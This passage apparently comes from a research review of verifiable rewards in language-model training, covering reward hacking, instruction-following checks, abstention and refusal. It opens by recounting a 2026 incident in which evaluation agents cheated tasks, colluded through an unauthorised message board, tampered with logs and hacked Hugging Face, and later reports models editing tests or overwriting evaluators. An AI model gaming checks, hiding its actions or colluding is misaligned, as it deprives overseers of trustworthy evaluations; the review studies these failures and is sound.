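The most serious incident so far occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, hacked the company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, writes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every ExploitGym task. They then worked together for days to make the scorer accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200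 agents, meant to work separately, communicated through an unauthorised message board.

noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account, reports that the apparent motive was to find out how the scorer worked. It also reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, which makes any conclusion about motive less certain. The incident shows how much effort current models can put into satisfying a scorer by unintended means, but because it happened during an evaluation, it does not show which part of the agents' training led to this behaviour.

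### Are programs harder to exploit than learned graders?

Gupta and Joshi cite two strong claims for programmatic rewards. One paper calls exact answer matching unhackable, and a survey presents RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a model cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

For answer matching, the claim is nearly right. A model that must produce a specific number has few other ways to pass, and rule-based checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers. Learned graders have done much worse in training. Huang and colleagues' model learned to satisfy a judge with meaningless symbols, which the rule-based checker had not accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment, in which researchers rewarded whole responses using a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score then fell from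 71.11% to 31.16%.

A correct answer can still earn a reward for behaviour the developer did not want. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) address models that had learned to give the right letter on medical multiple-choice questions without the reasoning the prompt requested. They subtract one penalty from the reward if the reasoning section resembles a bare statement of the answer, and another if too much text comes before that section. They report better formatting and less reward hacking, with good accuracy.

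The claim fails more clearly when a program tests only a consequence of what the developer wants. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi also review, models had to find a general rule that explained some labelled examples. The checker was deterministic and made no mistake about the labels, but it tested only whether the response predicted them correctly. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one did so on up to 74% of hard tasks.

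A programmatic check also fails when the model can alter it, as in *Countdown-Code*. Even if a compiler is hard to trick, the model may be able to edit a test file in the same folder as its code. Whether the reward comes from a program or a learned model therefore matters less than whether the model being trained can pass without doing the task.

### Repairs tested in training

Researchers have tested few defences with a model training against them, which is where defences matter most. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had done this for exploitable false positives, each on one task or a few models. Khalifa and colleagues compared several repairs on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from the version that had seen the tampered examples.

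| Repair | Reward hacking | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove hacking from the worked examples first | Near zero throughout training | About 78%, the highest of any repair |
| Reduce the reward for hacking | Below 20% | Recover and keep improving |
| Tell the model not to change the tests | Below 20% | About 40%, or zero with stricter wording |
| Tell the model to exploit the loophole in training, then remove the instruction | Almost none after training | Fall at first, then partly recover |

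Removing the bad examples worked best, but it requires a reliable way to recognise them. The researchers could check every puzzle exactly, which is rarely possible for real software. A penalty is often more practical because it needs only a program that detects changes to protected files. The penalty also reduced exploits outside the puzzle, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval.

The penalty can fail to discourage hacking when honest solutions are rare. A hacked response earned 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and a failed one earned 0. If two of eight responses hack and the rest fail, the penalty has no effect, because GRPO's standardisation gives each hack an advantage of +1.73 whether it earns 1 or 0.25. This calculation ignores a small reward for correct formatting. With p at 0.75, a single hack is discouraged only if at least two of the other responses solve the puzzle, because the group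 mean must exceed 0.25. This may help explain why larger penalties worked better.

Telling the model not to change the tests suppressed hacking but made it perform much worse. In *ImpossibleBench*, by contrast, strict prompt wording did not significantly change scores on the original LiveCodeBench problems. Those models were not being trained, so a prompt that works after training may still be a poor way to fix a flawed training reward.

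Inoculation prompting uses the opposite instruction, which permits the exploit during training. The model is meant to associate the exploit with the instruction and stop using it once the instruction is removed. Anthropic researchers have also studied the technique. They chose prompts by how strongly they elicited the unwanted behaviour, but this only roughly predicted how well the prompts protected against it, and longer training sometimes weakened the protection.

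*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests a different fix on the same puzzle. Its method, VARL, combines the test results with a reward learned from human demonstrations. With the tests alone, the model quickly learned to hack. With VARL, it hacked very little and solved almost as many puzzles as a model trained on the true result, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacking. According to the paper, VARL will not always prevent hacking and depends on demonstrations of the desired behaviour.

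Other repairs change the checker or the training update. For the rule-finding tasks, a checker that also tried each rule on an equivalent version of the problem kept the reward close to true performance. Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Wu and Tang (2026) in which a model could overwrite its evaluator and learned to do so in 99.9% of its responses. Wu and Tang found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied such shortcuts, then reduced the advantage assigned to responses that showed it strongly. The hacking rate fell to 24.9%, but the model still solved only 12.0% of the programming problems, up from 1.2%.

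Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, models that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed, but they had to use it on every second step to prevent the collapse caused by "python". In most cases the models kept writing the trigger alongside correct working, because it still earned the reward on steps that used the faulty checker.

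## Effects of answer-only training on behaviour that is not checked

Even when a model does not exploit its check, training on mathematics problems that include no behavioural constraints may change how well it follows such constraints on other tasks. The reweighting formula cannot predict this effect, but several studies have measured it.

### Mathematics problems with added instructions

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MathIF, a benchmark that adds behavioural constraints to 420 mathematics problems, ranging from GSM8K word problems to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. There are 15 constraints in four categories, and a Python program can check each one.

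| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Length | Use fewer than 500 words |
| Words and language | Answer only in Chinese |
| Format | Use no commas |
| Opening and ending | Finish with the phrase "Any other questions?" |

A third of the problems in MathIF have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. The researchers removed incompatible combinations of constraints by hand. Obedience has two scores: hard accuracy is the share of responses that obey every constraint, and soft accuracy is the average share of constraints obeyed. A response that obeys two of its three constraints counts as 0 towards hard accuracy and 2/3 towards soft accuracy. A separate score for correctness depends only on the final answer.

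Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-14B followed instructions best, with a hard accuracy of 50.7%. Size predicted accuracy poorly, since a 70-billion-parameter model scored 41.4%, below the 44.1% scored by the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

Adding the constraints also made 21 of the 23 models less accurate. Qwen3-14B's correctness fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its solutions) fell from 52.9% to 31.7%. These figures measure the effect of having constraints in the prompt, whether or not the model obeyed them. Part of the drop could also come from the answer check rejecting correct answers, if an instruction about punctuation or capitals changed how a model wrote them.

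In four models that Fu and colleagues examined more closely, responses that were both correct and obedient were rarer than responses that were only one or the other. They interpret this as a sign that models sacrifice one goal for the other, but this pattern can arise without a trade-off. For example, Qwen3-0.6B was correct 32% of the time and fully obedient 28% of the time. If the two were unrelated, 9% of its responses would be both, 23% only correct and 19% only obedient.

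### The same models before and after training

The 23 models differ in their starting points, data and training methods, and seven had no reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning, so comparing them cannot show what answer-only training does. Fu and colleagues therefore also trained four Qwen2.5 models, using a collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. For imitation, they trained the models on 18,000 correct solutions from QwQ-32B, a stronger model. For RL, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. Each cell below gives hard accuracy on MathIF, followed by average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

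| Model | Before training | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | RL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% / 1.2% | 7.9% / 4.2% | 7.9% / 12.5% | 9.5% / 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% / 13.6% | 7.9% / 23.1% | 7.6% / 32.8% | 10.5% / 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% / 18.9% | 7.9% / 14.4% | 7.1% / 24.7% | 8.3% / 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% / 20.7% | 8.1% / 29.1% | 8.6% / 40.7% | 7.9% / 32.6% |

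All four models followed instructions less often after RL alone, but most of the drops were small. On 420 problems, they were 2, 23, 4 and 8 responses, and only the drop for Qwen2.5-7B is clearly larger than chance would explain. Imitation reduced that model's instruction-following further. RL after imitation changed hard accuracy by at most three responses in any model, while mathematical accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points. Instruction-following may have had little further to fall, because a model that ignores its instructions will still satisfy some of them by accident, such as a generous word limit.

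The starting models also followed instructions badly, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that follow them well. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a more relevant comparison. After training on a few thousand conversational examples, an early version of R1 scored 71.7% on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks then raised its AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0% and left its IFEval score almost unchanged, at 72.0%. The reward covered correctness, format and consistency of language, but not the kinds of instruction in IFEval. R1-Zero, trained without the conversational examples, scored 46.6% on IFEval. This does not show that reinforcement learning damaged its ability to follow instructions, because its base model had never learned to follow them.

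### Longer reasoning

Reasoning length may explain some of the difference between these results. Fu and colleagues found that responses with longer reasoning followed fewer constraints. Difficulty could produce the same correlation, because models reason for longer on hard problems and also followed constraints less often on them.

To separate the two, the researchers lengthened the model's reasoning on GSM8K problems. Whenever the 1.5-billion-parameter model tried to stop, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as they increased the number of extensions from two to eight. They also trained the same model with different limits on response length, giving no reward to responses that exceeded the limit.

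| Length limit in training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.1% | 36.6% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 39.9% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.8% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 34.1% | 39.8% |

Every run rewarded only correct answers, yet obedience rose slightly with the shortest length limit and fell with the longest. The differences are small, but soft accuracy fell with each increase in the limit. Answer-only training may therefore reduce obedience mainly when it leads to longer reasoning.

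Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's soft accuracy rose by less than one point, and its correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%.

### Rewarding answers and obedience together

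A developer can also include instructions in the training. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that reasoning models follow complex instructions less well than ordinary chat models. That observation compares different models, but the paper also reports results for a single model before and after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on FollowBench, an instruction-following benchmark, fell from 55.1% to 49.4% after it was trained on worked examples of reasoning.

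Their remedy was to mix 6,430 mathematics and science questions with instructions that had one to five constraints. They broke each complex instruction into a series of easier ones by adding its constraints one at a time, so that the model would receive some reward early on. Programs checked the constraints that a simple rule could verify, such as a required JSON format. A reward model scored the others, such as writing for a particular audience.

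To train the reward model, Ren and colleagues compared responses to the same instruction with and without its last constraint. They labelled the response written with the constraint as obeying it and the other as breaking it. No stronger model had to label the responses, although GPT-4o had written the constraints. The reward for a response was its average score across its constraints. For mathematics and science questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

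With this training, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 improved from 61.7% to 71.7% on IFEval. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, although its scores on the two AIME competitions fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points. It also improved on kinds of constraint not included in the training, from 55.2% to 60.7% on one benchmark and from 25.2% to 27.0% on another. The remedy did not reverse every loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained this way scored 52.7% on FollowBench, still below its original score.

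The final stage of R1's training also combined reasoning problems with general instructions and preference rewards. In that stage, IFEval scores rose from 78.1% to 83.3% and AIME scores from 78.1% to 79.8%. Better reasoning therefore does not have to weaken instruction-following if the training rewards both. These results are from 2025, however, and Ren and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

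### Readability and language

A final-answer check also does not measure whether anyone can follow the solution. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level word problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew longer. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

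The researchers gave people 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They judged the starting model's solutions reliably but were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in training. The decline was greatest on problems the model could not solve consistently, where a human check would be most useful. Because the study followed one model through training, it is good evidence that the training caused the change.

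Kirchner and colleagues then made readability part of the reward. They trained a much smaller model to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded the main model for correct solutions that the small model also rated as likely to be correct. They also trained the main model to write convincing wrong solutions, and trained the small model on these so that it would be less likely to accept them. People found the main model's correct solutions as easy to judge as those of the starting model. The main model was more accurate than at the start, but less accurate than with the answer-only reward.

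The researchers suggested that a model could avoid this problem by separating its reasoning from the explanation it gives the user. Most of the reasoning models that Fu and colleagues tested do this, so their final explanations can be readable even when their reasoning is not. Unreadable reasoning is still harder for people to inspect.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model's training data, which was mostly in those two languages. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. R1 can still reason and reply in English when a user writes in a language other than English or Chinese.

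*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) studied several languages and reports that during GRPO training, reasoning reverts to the language that dominated the model's original training data, and that performance in less common languages falls severely. This fits the reweighting formula if models answer more accurately when they reason in their strongest language.

### Admitting that a question has no answer

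Answer-only training directly discourages a model from saying "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of guessing the answer, guessing earns an average reward of 0.05, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Although the check has no rule against admitting ignorance, training makes every lucky guess more probable.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems each. Before and after training, they tested the models on questions without an answer, such as a word problem with an essential number missing. The prompt told the models to answer "I don't know" if they did not know. All four gave that answer less often after training. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%.

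The researchers repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. This model declined to answer the same word problems 85% of the time. The rate rose from 1% or less to about 80% for the other 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Llama model, but reached only 4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. That model learned to decline reliably only when the share of unanswerable problems was raised to 30%.

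This training made models worse at ordinary problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, scored 85% on GSM8K instead of 90%. Some of the new training problems also rewarded the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's o3-mini had made them by altering ordinary problems. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample and found that about 13% of the alterations had failed, for example because the problem could still be solved.

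The training also affected responses to factual questions, which the two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models declined to answer 94% and 99% of the time. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But every question in that test was unanswerable, so a model that declined all factual questions would have scored 100%.

Results from Tülu 3 suggest that rewarding a model for obedience does not necessarily protect its other behaviour. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested versions of the model saved after each stage of training and found that it became less likely to decline unanswerable questions in the RLVR stage, which rewarded obedience to simple constraints as well as correct mathematics. RLVR was not the only cause, since on questions with missing context the sharpest drop came earlier, when the model learned from worked examples.

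*Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore trains a 3-billion-parameter model explicitly to abstain, using the unanswerable problems from Shi and colleagues. The model first learns from example responses that decline to guess and then either ask for the missing information or identify it.

### Refusing harmful requests

The evidence on harmful requests is more reassuring, though it is also disputed. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code against the Qwen2.5 models they started from. The six had 7 or 32 billion parameters. Some were existing open models, and the researchers trained others on GSM8K. Three started from instruction-tuned models, which probably had more safety training to lose than the starting models of the other three.

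The tests contained 1,418 prompts from five collections, including requests for hate speech and questions about physically dangerous acts. One trained model rated each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another classified it as harmful or not. Cho and colleagues report that RLVR maintained or improved safety while improving reasoning. They found this for both training algorithms, both model sizes, and both mathematics and code.

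Cho and colleagues also cite studies that found the opposite, including one by Kassianik and Karbasi (2025), in which safety guardrails weakened as models learned from task rewards. Differences in method could explain some of the disagreement. Cho and colleagues used plain harmful requests with a minimal prompt, so they did not test whether RLVR makes a model easier to trick with a disguised request. They also stopped training early and penalised drift from the starting model, both of which limit how much the model's behaviour can change.

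Cho and colleagues' theoretical argument gives less assurance than their experiments. They prove that safety stays the same if a response's chance of being safe is statistically independent of its chance of earning the reward, and that otherwise the change depends on how strongly the two are related. A reward of zero for everything outside mathematics would satisfy this condition on harmful requests, because safe and harmful responses would earn the same reward. But like the reweighting formula, the proof does not cover changes that carry over from mathematics problems to harmful requests.

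R1 cannot show how rewarding only correct answers affects safety, because DeepSeek trained it with a separate reward model for safety, built from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Some researchers also use the name RLVR for training that rewards refusal directly. In *Self-ReSET* (2026), a safety verifier grades each final response, which earns the reward only if it is safe and does not refuse a request that the model should answer. A model that remains safe after such training was rewarded for safety, so its results are weak evidence about the effects of rewarding only correct answers.

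## Writing a check for a single behavioural instruction

Training that checks only a model's answers affects how well it follows instructions only as a side effect, so some developers write checks for the instructions themselves. These checks are easiest to write when the text of a response shows whether the model obeyed, as with a word limit.

### Instructions that a short program can test

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that DeepSeek used to test R1's instruction-following. IFEval avoids human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, which make mistakes. It therefore leaves out instructions such as "write with a funny tone", which have no clear standard, and uses 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can check. These include required and forbidden words, limits on length, JSON output,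 text without capital letters and a set closing phrase. The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with at least one such instruction.

*AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, shows what the checker receives when developers use IFEval's checks for training. One prompt asks for tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The developers store the names of the two checks and their settings with the prompt. A simple version of the word check has three steps.

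1. Read the stored number, 100, and the stored relation, "less than".
2. Split the response at every space and line break, and count the pieces.
3. Return a pass if the count is below 100 and a fail otherwise.

This check needs no reference answer. It doesn't use the question about stress either, so it would also pass a short recipe for soup.

Even counting words involves choices. If each bullet point starts with an asterisk and a space, step 2 counts the asterisk as a word. A response with 97 words in three bullet points would then count as 100 words and fail.

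Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that very few instructions are completely verifiable. In their example, an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence in bold. The asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match, so a simple check rejects a response that followed the instruction. They therefore added a loose score, which also tests versions of the response without its asterisks, first line or last line, and passes the response if any version passes. This reduces false negatives but creates false positives, because a response that is too long may pass once a line is removed. In 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of the prompts by the strict score and 79.3% by the loose one.

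### From a benchmark to a reward

Lambert and colleagues used these tests as rewards in training Tülu 3. They added constraints from IFEval's list to ordinary requests from an earlier training set to make 14,973 prompts. Each kind of constraint had its own checking function, and a response that passed received the same reward as a correct answer in mathematics.

The gains were small. The 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval score rose from 81.1% to 82.4%, and the 70-billion-parameter model's from 82.6% to 83.2%. Some runs of the smaller model reached 84.8%, but they tended to do worse on other tests. The training constraints came from the same list as the test's, so even a large gain would not have shown that either model had improved at following instructions in general.

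### Unfamiliar constraints

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested this with IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. They collected some constraints from language model users and wrote others themselves. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

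Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraints, learning those constraints rather than the general skill. But the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so the gap partly reflects difficulty.

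One of their training experiments avoids this problem by keeping the constraints the same and changing only the numbers in them. For example, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences consistently scored lower on a test with limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the test's range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better.

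For training, the researchers wrote 29 more constraints with checking functions and combined them with IFEval's. They put several constraints in one prompt and used GRPO with the sum of the check results as the reward.

| Model | IFEval, before and after | IFBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own RLVR stage | 81.1% → 92.2% | 25.5% → 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% → 89.1% | 31.3% → 45.9% |
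| OLMo2, instruction-tuned | 61.7% → 74.5% | 16.7% → 44.6% |

The gains on IFBench suggest that the models learned more than the constraints they had practised, but the training and test constraints partly overlap. One constraint, which requires a keyword at a particular position in a particular sentence, has the same wording in both sets, and several others are closely similar. For instance, one training constraint requires a single palindrome, and one test constraint requires ten.

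Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the Tülu model on the same prompts with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses instead of rewards. GRPO scored ten points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%). In this experiment, GRPO's advantage was almost entirely on familiar constraints.

### Obeying the constraint instead of doing the task

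A checker for a constraint tests only that constraint, so a model can learn to ignore the rest of the request. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from training, in which the prompt is a word problem about the price of flowers that also requires at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The model's output repeats the keywords in bold over and over and never mentions flowers.

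To see whether this was a general tendency, the researchers removed the constraints from the test prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well each response answered what remained. The model's responses got higher ratings before the training than after it. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares the general quality of responses, also fell, by 12 points.

To fix this, they added a reward model. A response that passes the constraint check gains 1 point if its reward model score is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. A response that fails the check gets no adjustment.

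| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Constraint checks only | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Constraint checks and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

The reward model restored most of the general quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the combination as a good balance, which is fair for the IFEval result but less so for the result on new constraints.

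The formula also puts the constraint above the task, so a page of repeated keywords still scores higher than a helpful response that breaks the constraint. If a pass is worth 1, the page of keywords scores 0.5, the helpful response scores 0, and a good response that obeys the constraint scores 2.

Some of the constraints make this priority explicit. One in IFBench reads "Only output this sentence here, ignore all other requests", and three in the training set tell the model to copy text without answering or following it. The model can pass these checks only by abandoning the user's original request. In IFBench, the same user makes both demands, so obeying the later one is reasonable. Obeying the same sentence in a web page the model was asked to summarise would be dangerous, but the check would still pass the response.

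### Dividing constraints between code and a model judge

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) extended the reward to instructions that code cannot test. They call a constraint hard if simple rules can verify it and soft if it requires an understanding of meaning. Code checks length, keywords and some aspects of format, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges everything else, such as style and content. Each returns 1 only if the response meets all the constraints it checks, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

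Their training set, VerInstruct, has about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. To make it, the researchers took existing requests and responses and had a language model describe constraints that each response already satisfied. They added length limits based on the response's actual length. This method rarely produces unrealistic combinations of constraints, because at least one response should satisfy them all.

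Training on this set raised the IFEval score of an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4% to 84.5%. Its score on SysBench, which tests how well models follow system messages, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 improved from 59.9% to 75.6% on IFEval and from 16.9% to 26.5% on SysBench. General abilities mostly held steady or improved. The IFEval figures may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose which saved version of each model to report.

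They then trained the Tülu model with parts of the reward missing or changed. Multi-IF tests instruction following across several turns and languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4% | 40.3% | 63% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72% |
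| QwQ-32B for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B for soft constraints, no check on hard ones | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73% |
| Code for hard constraints, no check on soft ones | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Code for hard constraints, Qwen2.5-72B for soft ones | 76.9% | 48.5% | 71% |

When trained with code checks alone, the model improved on IFEval but fell four points below its starting score on CFBench. Peng and colleagues attribute the weak results to the many soft constraints in the training set, which the code did not check. The model judge contributed more than the code on all three benchmarks, though combining them gave the best results on two. Qwen2.5-72B was a much less effective judge than QwQ-32B on IFEval and Multi-IF. It is the larger model, but it does not reason at length before answering.

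Grading with a reasoning judge takes a lot of compute. QwQ-32B needed eight GPUs and about 180 seconds to grade a batch of responses, which was roughly 80% of the time for each training step. The researchers therefore trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's assessments. The smaller judge took about 120 seconds on a single GPU, and a model trained with it scored 80.0% on IFEval.

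### "Be concise" as a word limit

Developers can sometimes avoid a model judge by replacing a vague instruction with a measurable one. For example, if a system message says "be concise", the developer can test whether the response is under 100 words.

A user asks whether the museum opens on Mondays. The model replies: "Thank you for your question about the museum's opening hours. Opening hours are an important thing to check before any visit, and many people wonder about Mondays in particular. After considering your question carefully, I can tell you that the museum does not open on Mondays. I hope that this answers your question about whether the museum opens on Mondays." This response has 60 words and passes the check, although "No" would have answered the question.

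Another user asks for the 50 American states and their capitals. A list with no introduction or comment contains 120 words and fails the check, even though it could hardly be more concise.

The developer could lower the limit to 50 words to catch the padded reply, but this would reject more responses to questions that need a longer answer. No single limit suits both users, because the length of a concise answer depends on the question.

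These errors are systematic, so training can amplify them. On the museum question, the padded reply and "no" get the same reward, so training does not favour the shorter one. On the states question, a list that stops after 40 states can pass but every complete list fails, so the check would train the model to leave states out.

### How far programs reach

Instructions differ in how closely a program can test what they require.

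| A program can | Examples | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Decide exactly | Use no commas; write no capital letters; return valid JSON | The required property itself |
| Approximate | Be concise; write five sentences; avoid jargon | Something measurable that usually accompanies the property, such as a word count, full stops or a list of banned terms |
| Not decide | Be tactful; explain this so that a child understands; do not invent facts | Nothing in the wording that reliably shows obedience |

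A checker's accuracy can depend on details such as how it detects the end of a sentence. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) audited checkers for 30 kinds of constraint and found no discrepancies for about ten of them. One checker counted eight sentences in a response that had five sentences and a block of code, because it treated full stops in the code as sentence endings.

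A program can decide exactly whether a response contains the word "lithium". But if the instruction is to design a device without lithium, a proposal that says "this device contains no lithium" follows the instruction and fails the check. For this reason, *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) classifies forbidden and required terms in design briefs as matters of interpretation.

Checkers written by a language model can also contain mistakes. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for tool use, a model-written check for Markdown formatting required a heading, a list and emphasised text together. Human reviewers changed it to accept any one of them. Peng and colleagues found almost no errors in the simple code written for VerInstruct. However, a prompt they used to generate checkers includes an example that tests whether "huge" appears three times by searching for those four letters, which would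 also count "hugely".

For some instructions, a model can extract the relevant passage and code can check it. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng et al., 2025) collects constraints from 50 real agent applications and assigns each one to code, a model judge or a combination. To test whether an abstract has at least 100 words, for instance, a model extracts the abstract and a program counts the words. Qi and colleagues estimate that about 42.6% of constraints in real applications apply only under some condition, which has to be checked first.

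Estimates of how many constraints code can check vary with the source of the prompts and the definition.

- In VerInstruct, 22.3% of constraints concern length or keywords. The other 77.7% concern format, content or style. Peng and colleagues count format as soft in this figure because code cannot easily verify some kinds, such as a hierarchical structure.
- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) extracted 8,887 code-checkable constraints from about 5,000 VerInstruct prompts, or 1.78 per prompt. That would be about 29% of the dataset's average of 6.2. The most common kind required the response to contain a particular word or phrase.
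- In *Models Recall What They Violate*, 104 of 234 strict requirements in the design briefs (44.4%) included a number that a program could test against the text.

None of these figures comes from a representative sample of what people ask chat models to do. VerInstruct's constraints are synthetic, and design briefs probably contain more numerical limits than ordinary requests. Still, in all three cases, code can check fewer than half of the constraints.

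### Two checks that cannot both pass

Even exact checks do not help a model choose between contradictory instructions. Suppose the system message says "use no bullet points" and the user asks for exactly three. A program can check both instructions without error by counting bullet points.

| Response | No bullet points | Exactly three bullet points | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paragraphs | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
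| Three bullet points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two bullet points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two responses tie. If a group of eight contains four of each, the model learns nothing from it. If two of the eight have two bullet points and fail both checks, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58. The model then learns to obey one of the instructions, but the reward doesn't favour either. Rad and colleagues' analysis suggests that the more common of the equally rewarded responses would gradually displace the other, so the model would end up obeying the instruction it already obeyed more often. The stricter rule in *AM-Thinking-v1*, which gives a reward only if every check passes, would give all eight responses zero.

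Developers of these datasets have mostly avoided the problem by removing conflicts. Zhou and colleagues deleted illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and Pyatkin and colleagues kept a list of constraints that their program must not combine. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) still removes conflicting combinations from its tests. This makes sense for measuring whether a model can follow an instruction, but it gives the model no practice in choosing between conflicting ones. Real prompts sometimes require such choices. In AgentIF, about a quarter of the instructions include a constraint that governs other constraints, for example by selecting one of them or ranking them.

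A developer can break the tie with weights, which Pyatkin and colleagues' reward formula allows. If the ban on bullet points counts double, plain paragraphs earn 2 and three bullet points earn 1. But in another conversation the system message may require three bullet points while the user wants none, and the same weights would reward disobeying the system message. Each weight has to depend on which message its instruction came from, and neither check uses that information.

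## Training on conflicts between instructions with programmatic checks

Since 2025, several research groups have trained models on contradictory instructions by ranking the instructions and then writing a check only for the one the model should follow.

### How the instruction hierarchy works

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) says the original version ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool output. OpenAI later added developer messages between the system and the user. For example, if the system message contains a secret PIN and forbids the model to reveal it, the model should refuse a user who asks for it.

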